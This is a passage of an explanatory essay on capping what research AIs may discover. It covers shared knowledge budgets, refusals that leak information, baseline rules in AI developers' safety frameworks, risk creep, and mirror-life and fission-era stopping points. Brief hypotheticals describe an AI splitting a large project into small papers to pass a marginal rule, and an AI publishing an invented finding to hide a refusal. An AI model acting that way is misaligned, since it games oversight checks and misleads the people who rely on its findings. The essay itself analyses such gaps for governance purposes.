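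Their solution adds quotas for the sites where people see advertisements and the sites where they buy, and limits how many sites can open a new quota after a single user action. With a quota of 0.75 for each selling site and a limit of two new sites per action, one click could open selling quotas worth at most 1.5 of the 4 units. How much of the budget is used then depends on what real people do, and extra names bring little benefit.

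Research has no equivalent of a click, but the shares could go to developers, laboratories or approved projects. A thousand copies of an agent would then draw on one share. Someone would still have to decide how much a university should get compared with a large company, and DProvDB assumes an administrator with the authority to set privilege levels.

### Records that rivals would have to share

In a database, one system answers every question and keeps every record. Competing AI developers each keep their own records, and few would willingly share them with a rival, because the records would show what their agents are working on and how far the work has got.

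The advertising standard is a partial answer, because the browser keeps the advertisers' accounts and advertisers don't see one another's. The trusted service adds up encrypted reports without revealing what any one person contributed. Developers could similarly send encrypted totals to a neutral body, which would publish only the amount left in the common budget.

Adding up the totals is easier than deciding how many bits each finding should count for, which has to come first and depends on findings that other developers may not have published. If one company's AI had the letter about the two sisters and another's had the parish register, each company would correctly report zero bits. The neutral body could notice the combination only by reading the findings themselves.

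A body that could do so would hold the most sensitive collection of partial results in the field. It could hold less by asking for full details only when work comes close to something it already considers dangerous, but it would then miss combinations that nobody had thought of. The browser also works for the person whose data it protects, whereas a developer that kept its own account would have a commercial interest in understating how much of the budget its findings use, so outsiders would need some way to audit its figures.

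### Contributors who never pay

A common budget, like separate ones, doesn't bind people outside the scheme or AIs whose developers have not joined. Their work lowers $d(K)$, which reduces the budget $B(K)$ left for members. In the example, once outsiders have contributed 60 units along the shortest route, the members' budget is zero even if they have contributed nothing. This accounting is correct, but it places all the restraint on those who agreed to it. A developer might reasonably ask why it should give up research because of work done by a competitor outside the scheme.

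No change to the bookkeeping will stop an outsider, so the only real remedy is to bring more contributors into the scheme. The common budget still keeps members from contributing to the last 40 units. How long this delays the result depends on how many capable researchers are outside the scheme and whether they are working on the same line of research.

### What a refusal reveals

When a budget blocks a finding, the refusal can reveal information. Database researchers noticed this in systems that check each question against earlier answers and refuse any question whose answer would expose a secret. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three private numbers. An analyst asks for their sum and learns that it is 15. The analyst then asks for the largest number, and the system refuses to answer.

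The largest number can't be below 5, or the sum would be less than 15. If it were above 5, learning it would not reveal any one person's number, so the system would have answered. The denial was meant to protect the numbers, but it shows that the largest is 5, so all three must be 5.

The same thing could happen in the museum. Suppose 64 possible donors remain, and the AI must not reduce the list below 16. Someone asks whether the donor belonged to a rowing club that had 12 of the 64 as members. If the answer is no, the AI can give it, because 52 names remain. If the answer is yes, only 12 names would remain, so the AI has to refuse, and anyone who knows the rule can infer the answer from the refusal.

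*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a solution. An auditor is simulatable if someone who knows only the past questions, the past answers and the new question could predict whether it will refuse. Its decision then can't depend on the secret answer, so a refusal reveals nothing about that answer. In the museum, the AI would consider both possible answers before it looked at the club's records. Since one of those answers would break the limit, it would refuse whichever was true.

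This protection also blocks some harmless answers. The AI would withhold the no as well as the yes, even though the no would have left 52 names. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a later method that keeps denials from leaking information for several kinds of question, including sums, maxima and minima. Research questions are harder to handle this way because an AI often can't list all the possible answers in advance.

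Simulatable refusals hide the answer but still show that some possible answer would go too far, so a reader can infer that the line of work matters. Readers already know this if the limits are public, but if the limits are secret, a series of refusals could gradually reveal where they lie. A developer could avoid pointing to a particular step by stopping work across a whole area well before the limit, but this would also stop more harmless research.

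Shared budgets create another leak, because a refusal may depend on what other agents have done. Tholoniat and colleagues describe analysts who each make a first measurement and ask a follow-up question only if the result is high. When the true value is high, many of them ask, and the shared budget runs out sooner. A newcomer whose question is refused can infer that the others probably saw high values. With individual budgets of 1, their proof covers cases with at least 18 other analysts. Similarly, a research AI that found the shared budget for one line of research nearly used up could infer that others had made progress there, even if they had published nothing.

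The advertising standard tries to hide refusals. According to W3C, a site always receives a valid report, so it can't learn from the report what happened elsewhere. The report is empty when the budget has run out, but encryption keeps the site from seeing that. This does not restore the individual guarantees, since Tholoniat and colleagues' argument also covers refusals that an advertiser can't see directly. The empty reports also distort the totals. Advertisers may accept some distortion, but a research AI that published an empty or invented finding to disguise a refusal would mislead everyone who built on it.

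Unlike a database, which has to respond when an analyst asks a question, a research AI that chooses its own problems can drop a line of work without announcing it. This is an advantage only if the AI stops before other people expect a result. For example, a laboratory that has published four papers in a series and promised a fifth will have to give a reason for not producing it.

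## Whether the limit should move as public knowledge grows

The common budget in the twelve-AI example shrank whenever outsiders published, because it depended on how far away the forbidden result still was. AI developers mostly set their limits in other ways. Some compare a new model with the tools of a past year, and others with whatever is already available. Depending on the comparison, the same twelve projects can all pass or almost all fail.

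### Three rules for the same twelve projects

Suppose again that a forbidden result is 100 units of work away from the shared knowledge stock. Twelve projects of 8 units each lie along one route to it, and each builds on the one before. The AIs publish each project as soon as they finish it.

A marginal rule compares what an agent would produce with what is publicly known now. Suppose it allows each project to add up to 10 units. The first project adds 8 and passes. Once that project is public, its results count as known, so a second project that adds another 8 also passes, and so do ten more in the same way. Together, the twelve projects add 96 units.

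A fixed-baseline rule measures each project against what was publicly known on a set date, here the day before the first project began. With the same allowance of 10 units, the first project passes. The second fails because it relies on the first, so it would take a reader from that date 16 units forward. All the later projects fail for the same reason.

A remaining-distance rule stops all work on a line once the remaining distance falls to a set value. If that value is 40 units and no project may take the distance below it, seven projects pass and leave 44 units, but the rule blocks the eighth because it would leave 36.

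Let $K_0$ be the stock on the set date and $K$ the stock now. Let $X$ be the agent's output and any earlier findings it repeats or relies on.

| Rule | Test | Result with no outside papers | Result if outside papers first add 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $d(K) - d(K \cup X) \le 10$ | 12 pass, 4 units left | 12 pass, forbidden result reached |
| Fixed-baseline | $d(K_0) - d(K_0 \cup X) \le 10$ | 1 passes, 92 left | none pass, 94 left |
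| Remaining-distance | $d(K \cup X) \ge 40$ | 7 pass, 44 left | 6 pass, 46 left |

The marginal rule and the remaining-distance rule both move the limit as public knowledge grows, but in opposite directions. Under the marginal rule, an AI may always go 10 units beyond what is public, so the more others publish, the closer it may come to the result. Under the remaining-distance rule, each outside paper on the route to the result reduces how much the AIs may contribute.

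The marginal rule also fails at the last step. Once 10 units or fewer remain, it allows an AI to produce the forbidden result itself, because that step is small. A single AI could carry out all twelve projects and pass every time, because its own papers are added to the stock. It could also split a project of 24 units, which would fail, into three papers of 8 units that would each pass.

The gap between one project and seven depends partly on the numbers chosen. A fixed-baseline rule with an allowance of 60 units would also pass seven projects, or six if the outside papers came first. The fixed-baseline and remaining-distance rules diverge later, as the set date recedes into the past.

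### What goes wrong with a fixed date

Suppose outsiders publish 11 units of work after the set date, and someone asks a research AI to summarize it. The summary would give a reader from that date 11 units, which exceeds the limit. Although the papers are public, the AI can't explain them, correct a mistake in them, or do harmless work that relies on them. More such material appears every year, so a rule meant to hold back new findings increasingly prevents the AI from repeating published ones.

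A fixed date can also be too permissive. In the case of the two sisters, suppose the letter became public after the set date. The parish register entry reveals nothing about the donor when judged against what was public on that date, so the AI may publish it. Anyone who has read the letter then knows the donor's name. The fixed baseline leaves out the letter, which the other two rules take into account.

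A developer could move the date forward from time to time. If it did so after every project, the rule would become the marginal rule and all twelve projects would pass. If it did so once a year, one project would pass each year, and the AIs would come within 4 units of the result after twelve years instead of at once. The allowance would then limit only how fast the AIs advance. The delay may be worth having if someone uses it to prepare, but it doesn't keep the result out of reach.

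A fixed date has the advantage that nobody can loosen the rule by publishing something. It also gives outside reviewers the same basis for comparison every year.

### Baselines in developers' safety frameworks

Developers have faced the same choice in their safety frameworks, the documents that set their capability thresholds. These frameworks mostly concern what a model could help a user do, while a knowledge budget concerns what the model itself discovers, but both need a baseline for comparison.

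Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares models with the tools available in a fixed year. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The same year appears as an example in the test for which dangers OpenAI tracks most closely, which must involve outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools and without advanced AI. For models that speed up AI research, the comparison year is 2024. The advantage of using 2021 is that it predates ChatGPT, so a new model can't be judged harmless merely because other chatbots already offer the same help.

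OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet laws in California and the European Union, keeps the 2021 comparison for the middle of three risk tiers. The lowest tier, however, compares the model with "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no date. If a search engine can now find instructions that nobody could have found in 2021, a model that gives a novice the same instructions might belong in the middle tier by the 2021 comparison and in the lowest tier by the undated one.

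The 2021 date may not last. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it believes no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Other developers have compared their models with current tools. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) collects the wording of the frameworks in force in October 2025. Microsoft considered what a model added to the tools and information already available, including models that anyone can download. Amazon asked whether a model gave material help beyond public research and existing tools. Meta's critical threshold applied only if a harmful scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

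If two models are each enough to cause the harm, neither meets Meta's threshold, read literally, because the scenario would still occur if only one of them were missing. Dividing responsibility according to what would be missing without each contributor has the same flaw. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

### Weaker safeguards after a competitor's release

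Some frameworks go further and let a developer lower its own safeguards because a competitor has weak ones. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations that had published frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has the most detailed clause. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards, provided it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

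Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since replaced, allowed a similar reduction on the grounds that the added risk from Anthropic would be small. The company promised that in such a case it would also press the US government to regulate. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a line that made its adoption of safeguards depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It kept a provision for lighter security when public models with weaker security have about the same abilities.

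These clauses are fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government, while OpenAI's first framework had no such clause.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would be a good defense against a downward spiral if developers could see one another's safeguards clearly. Suppose one could score safeguards out of 100. Developer A is at 80, developer B is at 50, and both have OpenAI's clause. A may drop to 51. B then has no excuse to go lower, because A is still more protective.

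Suppose A and B each underestimate the other by 5 points. A thinks B is at 45 and drops to 46. B, at 50, thinks A is at 41 and drops to 42. A then thinks B is at 37 and drops to 38. The safeguards keep falling even though each believes at every step that it is the more careful one.

Williams and colleagues consider mistakes like this likely. Developers keep some safeguards confidential, and a model's behavior doesn't reveal all of them. Two companies may also get equal protection from different methods. Judging the capabilities of the other company's model is no easier. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having established whether its own model had passed the threshold that required them.

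OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in *People must remain in control of the future*, which refers to the company's training pause of September 2026 and describes making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in that position would have trouble rigorously confirming that a competitor's safeguards are weaker.

### Risk creep

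The twelve projects that pass the marginal rule are an example of what the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls "risk creep". The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, uses the term for a series of models that each add too little risk to cross any threshold but together add a great deal. It also warns that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

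*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. With a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe at release even though the total risk has become unacceptable. The paper recommends that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

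A research AI's developer could follow the same advice by reporting two figures for each project: its progress beyond the current stock and the total progress since a fixed date. For the twelfth project these would be 8 and 96, and a reader who saw only the 8 would have no reason to worry.

Reducing the total afterward is harder for research than for AI models. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts or add safeguards to it, but can't take back a published finding. If twelve small findings have brought a forbidden result within 4 units, the only ways left to reduce the danger are to prevent the last step or prepare for it.

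Williams and colleagues distinguish risk creep, which they compare to a frog in slowly heating water, from a faster "race to the bottom", in which one developer abandons a safeguard and many others follow at once. They say either could happen even if every developer assessed its competitors perfectly.

Comparing a new system with existing ones need not weaken safety. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That standard becomes stricter as the best systems improve. Under the competitor clauses, the standard becomes looser, because the developer with the weakest safeguards triggers the change. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

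Standard risk management also makes the decisions in a different order. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, then reduces the risk until it meets them. The review finds that new AI safety practices often depart from established risk management and may undermine it. The finding covers the field as a whole, but a level of acceptable risk that rises whenever a competitor is careless seems a fair example.

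### When restraint would change nothing

There is still a good argument for marginal reasoning. If a result will become public on Friday whatever a research AI does, withholding it on Thursday protects people for at most a day. Withholding it may also lose considerable benefits, since the work might have helped patients or corrected an error. OpenAI and Anthropic justified their competitor clauses in much the same way, arguing that strict safeguards on one model reduce the total risk very little if people can use another model that lacks them.

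The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while careless ones continue, and that companies may be unable to maintain it without common standards. Threats also change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. Marginal comparisons are also more practical, because judging whether one model is more dangerous than another is easier than estimating the absolute chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Similarly, a specialist may be able to judge that a paper is a small advance without knowing how far away the forbidden result is.

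This argument depends on the claim that other people would have produced the same result at about the same time. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which an AI developer can lower its safeguards to match a competitor's without raising the risk of misuse. Bad actors must know about the competitor's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The researchers doubt that the first two conditions hold in some cases, and think the third is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths.

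An AI that repeats a public finding can still help people reach a forbidden result. The finding may be buried in an obscure journal, and the AI may repeat it in a prominent place, where it reaches people who would never have seen it. The finding may be public in a form that few people can use, and the AI may restate it in a form that more people can. The AI's version may also include a detail that the earlier paper lacks and that completes a route to the forbidden result. A marginal rule, which counts only what an AI adds to public knowledge, would miss all of this if it treated the finding as already public.

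Even when the conditions hold, what one laboratory gains by restraint depends on how many others show it. Suppose ten laboratories could each take a certain step toward a forbidden result. Each is equally likely to take it on any given day and would need a year on average. With $n$ of them working independently, the average wait for the first success is about

$$\frac{365}{n} \text{ days}.$$

If all ten laboratories work on it, the step comes after about 37 days. If one holds back, it comes after about 41, so that laboratory delays it by only about four days. Its director could reasonably decide that four days are not worth the loss of useful research. But all ten directors could decide the same, and if all ten held back, none of them would take the step.

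| Laboratories that hold back | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37 days |
| 1 | 41 days |
| 5 | 73 days |
| 9 | 365 days |
| 10 | no step from any of the ten |

Each additional laboratory's restraint brings more benefit as more laboratories join. Google DeepMind made this point in its September 2025 framework, writing that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". This is a strong argument for common rules, but a weaker one for dropping a safeguard when one competitor has dropped it, because each departure also makes restraint less useful for the developers that remain.

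A remaining-distance rule is also compatible with the Forum's point that threats change, since the minimum distance can change too. Suppose the community chose 40 units to allow time for a countermeasure, and the countermeasure is now ready. The community might then lower the minimum to 20, and ten of the twelve projects could go ahead instead of seven. OpenAI has proposed something similar for highly capable AI, with limits that change as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow. In both cases the limit loosens because people are better protected. A competitor's release doesn't justify loosening the limit in this way, since it usually leaves people less protected.

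### Acts that harm only together

The directors' calculation assumes that an act which makes almost no difference does almost no harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against this assumption in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim could notice the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause severe pain. Each torturer can therefore claim to have harmed nobody. Parfit thinks they all act wrongly, because an act that harms no one by itself can still be wrong as part of a set of acts that together do harm.

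Parfit says the same about cases where more people act than are needed to cause the harm, such as when two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. Research can have this structure too. Suppose fifteen AIs each contribute 8 units toward a result that takes 100, for a total of 120. If one or two of them had held back, the others would still have reached the result, with 112 or 104 units. If three had held back, the total would have fallen short, at 96. No AI made a difference on its own, but on Parfit's view that doesn't excuse the people responsible for any of them.

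Some courts reason in a similar way. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, since exposure at the other four mines would have caused the cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

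In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan replied to Parfit that harmless acts can't add up to a harm in this way. If the victims go from mild pain to agony, at least one press must change how they feel. A torturer doesn't know whether his press will be the one that does, so he risks causing harm. Kagan thinks this risk explains why pressing the button is wrong, without any special principle about sets of acts.

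His argument suits research well, because many results have a clear point of completion. Suppose an AI knows only that everyone else will contribute between 0 and 200 units, with every total equally likely. Its own 8 units complete the 100-unit result if the others' total falls between 92 and 100, which has a probability of

$$\frac{8}{200} = 4\%.$$

If the result would do a thousand times as much harm as the small project would do good, the project's expected harm is 40 times its benefit.

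Kagan and Parfit disagree about an AI that knows for certain that others will reach the result without it. On Kagan's account, its contribution then has no chance of making the difference, so it isn't wrong on that ground. Parfit would still object if the AI's work belongs to the set of contributions that together do the harm. Developers will seldom have that certainty. They may know that a competitor could finish the work without knowing that it will, and the competitor may be waiting to see what they do.

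Neither view supports a rule that ignores every addition below 10 units. Parfit would add the contributions together, as a common budget does, while Kagan would ask how likely each one is to be decisive. An AI applying Kagan's test needs to estimate the remaining distance, because a step of 8 units is much more likely to complete the result when 10 units are left than when 100 are.

Estimates of the remaining distance will be rough. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI has treated some models as past a threshold because it could not rule out that they had reached it. Assessors could apply the same precaution to a remaining-distance rule. If they put the distance between 35 and 70 units and the minimum is 40, work would stop until they could narrow the range. Limiting the size of each step would also help. With a minimum of 40 and a maximum step of 10, the same seven projects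 would pass, but an advance that turned out to be larger than 10 units would need a separate review before anyone published it.

### Once the forbidden result is public

When someone publishes the forbidden result, the remaining distance falls to zero and the three rules give very different instructions.

Under the marginal rule, an AI may repeat and explain the result freely, because nothing it says about the result itself adds to what is public. Under the fixed-baseline rule, which here produces the most extreme form of the library problem, it may not mention the result in any useful detail, however widely others have printed it. It couldn't help a journalist check the claim or an engineer design a defense that depended on understanding it.

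Once a forbidden result is published, the remaining distance to it is zero, and the effect of the remaining-distance rule depends on its wording. If the rule stops all work on that line of research whenever the distance is below 40, the ban continues even though there is nothing left to keep out of reach. If it stops only work that shortens the distance, it allows all work, because the distance can't get any shorter. The designers should settle this in advance, since the people applying the rule on the day of publication will be in a hurry.

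Lifting the limit completely may be a mistake, because a result can be public without everyone believing it. Suppose a newspaper names Anna as the museum's donor and readers are 90% sure that it is right. Their remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

If an AI that has seen the museum's records confirms the name, it removes all of readers' remaining uncertainty about which sister it is. The confirmation reveals almost half as much information as it would have if nobody had published anything and readers had thought the two sisters equally likely.

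The number of people who can use a result also matters. The stock and the remaining distance describe what the research community as a whole could reach. They don't change when an AI explains a published method to a million people who could not have followed the original paper, but the danger may change a great deal. OpenAI compares what novices can do with a model to what they could do with the tools of 2021, which captures this better than any measure of distance. An old baseline is therefore useful for checking how much an AI helps individual users, even after the result is public. But using it to decide what an AI may discover leads to the library problem.

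Publication may also bring a different forbidden result closer. A published method might work only once in a hundred attempts, and a reliable version would then be a separate result that still takes more work to reach. In the museum's case, once the newspaper has printed the donor's name, the archive's AI no longer has a reason to hide it, but may have a new reason to withhold the donor's address.

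## Agreed stopping points and researchers who do not stop

A remaining-distance rule needs an estimate of how far away the forbidden result is. Researchers can do without the estimate if they choose one recognizable step on the way to the result and agree not to take it. Biologists are debating such an agreement for mirror life, cells built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. No such cell exists yet. The debate is the clearest current attempt to stop a whole field short of a result.

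### Two useful fields that meet

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost only one. Chemists can make the other. The body's enzymes fit the natural form and hardly break down its mirror image, so a mirror-image drug could last longer and provoke a milder immune reaction. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes such molecules as "not a focus of concern".

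Researchers in a separate field are trying to build an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. They want to understand how life works and to make cells that produce useful chemicals, and they do not need mirror-image molecules to do this.

Sebastian Oehm, who helped write a 2024 warning about mirror life, told BBC Science Focus that making it would take both "the ingredients and the recipe". Mirror-image chemistry supplies the ingredients, and synthetic-cell researchers are looking for the recipe. A cell with every part reversed should in theory work just as an ordinary cell does, so a recipe for an ordinary cell would provide much of the recipe for a mirror cell. Jack Szostak of the University of Chicago argues in *The story of mirror life* (2025) that the two fields are nearing the point where someone could combine them.

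Mirror life resembles the case of the two sisters, with whole research fields in place of the letter and the parish register. A new mirror-image molecule seems to bring a mirror cell hardly any closer until someone can assemble a cell from parts, and a better synthetic cell seems to help just as little without the mirror-image parts. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report that accompanied the 2024 warning concluded that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life by default if nobody raised serious concerns.

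### The warning of December 2024

*Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* with 38 authors and a 299-page technical report. It warned that a mirror bacterium could escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognize natural molecules by their shape, and might also escape the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The paper argued that nobody should create such an organism, even one with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence showed that these fears were wrong.

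Some of the researchers had themselves worked toward making mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project to design and build them.

The danger remains a prediction because no mirror bacterium exists. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, says that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and probably not survive well. Ireland reports that early computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against one, while the evidence that it could evade the immune system is less certain.

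### Choosing the step

The warning was clear about the final result but gave little guidance on the work that leads up to it. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria. But they object that readers could take the warning to permit all work until the last step is almost trivial, or to prohibit any work that might someday help make them. The second reading has no natural limit, because "All biochemistry produces precursor knowledge."

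One proposal is to set barriers along the route, where researchers would stop and reassess before anyone went further. A good barrier must be clear enough that everyone can tell when work has crossed it, and must mark a difference that people care about. The model is the line in human gene editing between changes to one patient's body and changes that the patient's descendants would inherit. A rule that allows editing only for "serious" disease isn't clear enough, since people disagree about whether deafness counts. A limit on the intelligence of animals that researchers may combine with human cells doesn't mark a difference that matters, because there is no good reason to stop at rats and not pigs.

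Their five candidates run from the least to the most dangerous. Two concern the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins.

| Barrier | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome made from scratch | Stops progress early | Gives up research that has nothing to do with mirror life |
| A mirror-image ribosome | Easy to recognize, and no mirror cell could live without one | Gives up a better way of making mirror-image drugs |
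| A membrane or wall around mirror-image machinery | Without an enclosure there is no cell | Very close to the result, and hard to stop afterward |
| A mirror cell that cannot reproduce | The danger comes from growth | Little reason to get this far except to go further |
| A mirror cell that cannot live outside tightly controlled conditions | Keeps the organism out of the environment | The 2024 warning rejects even contained organisms |

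Evans and colleagues don't insist on any of these, but they suggest that the mirror ribosome could serve as the prohibited step for now.

The formula for remaining distance shows why a single step can be enough. Suppose every route to the forbidden result includes the finding $s$, which takes $w(s)$ units of work. As long as $s$ is missing from the shared knowledge stock $K$,

$$d(K) \ge w(s),$$

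whatever else researchers publish. Nobody has to measure the rest of the route or add up contributions. Chemists and cell biologists can work freely on everything else, and one missing piece still separates them from the result.

The guarantee disappears if some route avoids $s$. Scientists have published suggestions for other ways to make a mirror cell, though there is little evidence that any would work. Step $s$ may also become easier. Evans and colleagues expect work on a mirror ribosome to begin with learning how to build an ordinary one, which their second barrier would allow. If $w(s)$ falls from 30 units to 10, two-thirds of the protection is lost even if everyone keeps the agreement.

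In September 2025 the US National Academies held a workshop on these questions at the request of a nonprofit set up to continue the discussion that the warning started. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records that Ellington thought a mirror ribosome might be a red line, although he had earlier doubted that mirror bacteria would thrive. James Smith, of the nonprofit, asked for unambiguous milestones at which research would stop while people weighed the evidence. Participants also asked how hard further progress would be after a mirror ribosome, since large technical hurdles may remain. The proceedings report individual opinions, and the workshop reached no consensus.

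### An objection from inside the field

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China leads a group that has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror-image ribosome. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) accepts that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment, but thinks limits on basic research are premature. He compares such limits to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

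His main concern is that the limits would hold back useful research. Dozens of mirror-image molecules are in development as drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases, and he expects that a mirror ribosome would greatly speed up the search for more. Mirror-image enzymes might also break down plastic without quickly decaying themselves. He also argues that a mirror organism is well beyond present science. His group took nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror-image protein, and a cell has hundreds or thousands of kinds of components.

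Zhu has an interest in the outcome, but he also knows the difficulties firsthand. His argument is strongest against a general ban on mirror-image molecules, which the 2024 warning did not propose. It is weaker against a stop at the ribosome alone, because chemists can already make many mirror-image molecules without one. WHO argues that better chemical methods might meet medical needs without mirror bacteria. Such methods would also reduce what patients lose if nobody builds the ribosome, though by how much is uncertain, since a ribosome might make long molecules far more cheaply.

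As an alternative, Zhu proposes that governments review the rules when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He expects a mirror version to be so much harder to build that there would still be time to act.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of adaptive approach in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They see few reliable early warning signs and think the first successful experiment could also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. The disagreement is largely about $w(s)$. Waiting adds little risk and preserves useful research if the work left after Zhu's checkpoint would take decades, but if it would take two years, a review that starts at the checkpoint could easily finish too late.

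### The position in 2026

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. According to Ireland, several American funders have said they won't fund research aimed at creating mirror life, while the main British funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. In February 2026 he found no sign of a binding moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist, told him that a ban on work aimed directly at mirror life should be an easy first step, but that limits on earlier stages of research were much harder to set.

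WHO puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away, and Noema reports that most experts expect it to take between one and three decades. According to a Think Global Health article, no known scientist still has mirror life as a goal. Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have stated this goal, though this may refer to projects that have since ended.

The other field has moved quickly. On 1 July 2026 the University of Minnesota's *World’s first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell assembled from non-living components. Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive* explains that the cells copy their own DNA, grow and divide, but only with researchers' help. Kate Adamala, the first author of the 2024 warning, is one of the project's two leaders. Her work is consistent with the warning, which was about mirror organisms, because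 SpudCell is not one. But it adds to the recipe that Oehm described, and none of the stopping points under discussion, except perhaps the strictest, would have prevented it.

SpudCell also makes Zhu's checkpoint look less clear than it did in 2025. A cell that divides with help is not obviously self-replicating, but it is much closer than anything before it. Tucholski (2026) points out in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* that synthetic cells range continuously from simple chemical assemblies to entities with a genome, so rules based on categories fit them badly. If each new version needs a little less help, people could argue for years about whether anyone had reached the checkpoint.

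### What a stopping point does to those who ignore it

At least one researcher has crossed the line in gene editing that Evans and colleagues write has held for 50 years. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and no rush of imitators followed. A rule against inherited changes can survive a violation like this because the harm falls on a few people, but a single violation of a rule against a self-spreading organism might be enough to defeat the rule's purpose, since the harm could keep spreading.

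In a reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a RAND scientist argues that people who wanted to cause a catastrophe could not do the long and expensive basic research by themselves. "The way to stop them is to not do their work for them," the scientist writes. Law-abiding laboratories should therefore stop early enough that nobody else could complete the remaining work, even if this means giving up some useful research.

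On this view, the agreement doesn't need everyone's consent. Suppose the result takes 100 units of work, and a group that ignores the agreement can do 20. That group fails if the others stop with 40 units left, but succeeds if they stop with 15 left. The agreement works only against groups much weaker than those who keep it, and it gives no protection against a well-funded state laboratory that could do all 100 units alone. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work with China first, and to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so.

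### The fission papers

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm. But at least one physicist had tried to stop much earlier, as Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976).

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later assigned a patent on it to the British navy to keep it secret. In January 1939 he learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms, and the reaction might grow into an explosion. On 2 February Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was likely to look for the neutrons, and raised the possibility of keeping such results out of print.

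Joliot did not agree to wait. On 18 March *Nature* published his group's evidence that fission releases neutrons. Two teams at Columbia University, one with Szilard and one with Enrico Fermi, had found the same thing. They had just sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked it to delay printing them. At the end of March, Szilard's circle cabled colleagues abroad, proposing that everyone withhold further results. The British were willing to cooperate. Joliot's group replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. Joliot also believed in open science, and his group stood to lose credit if someone else published first.

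The Americans gave up and released their papers. On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of three to four neutrons for each split, which was too high but made a chain reaction look likely. Within days, physicists in Hamburg and Göttingen wrote to the German authorities about the military and economic possibilities.

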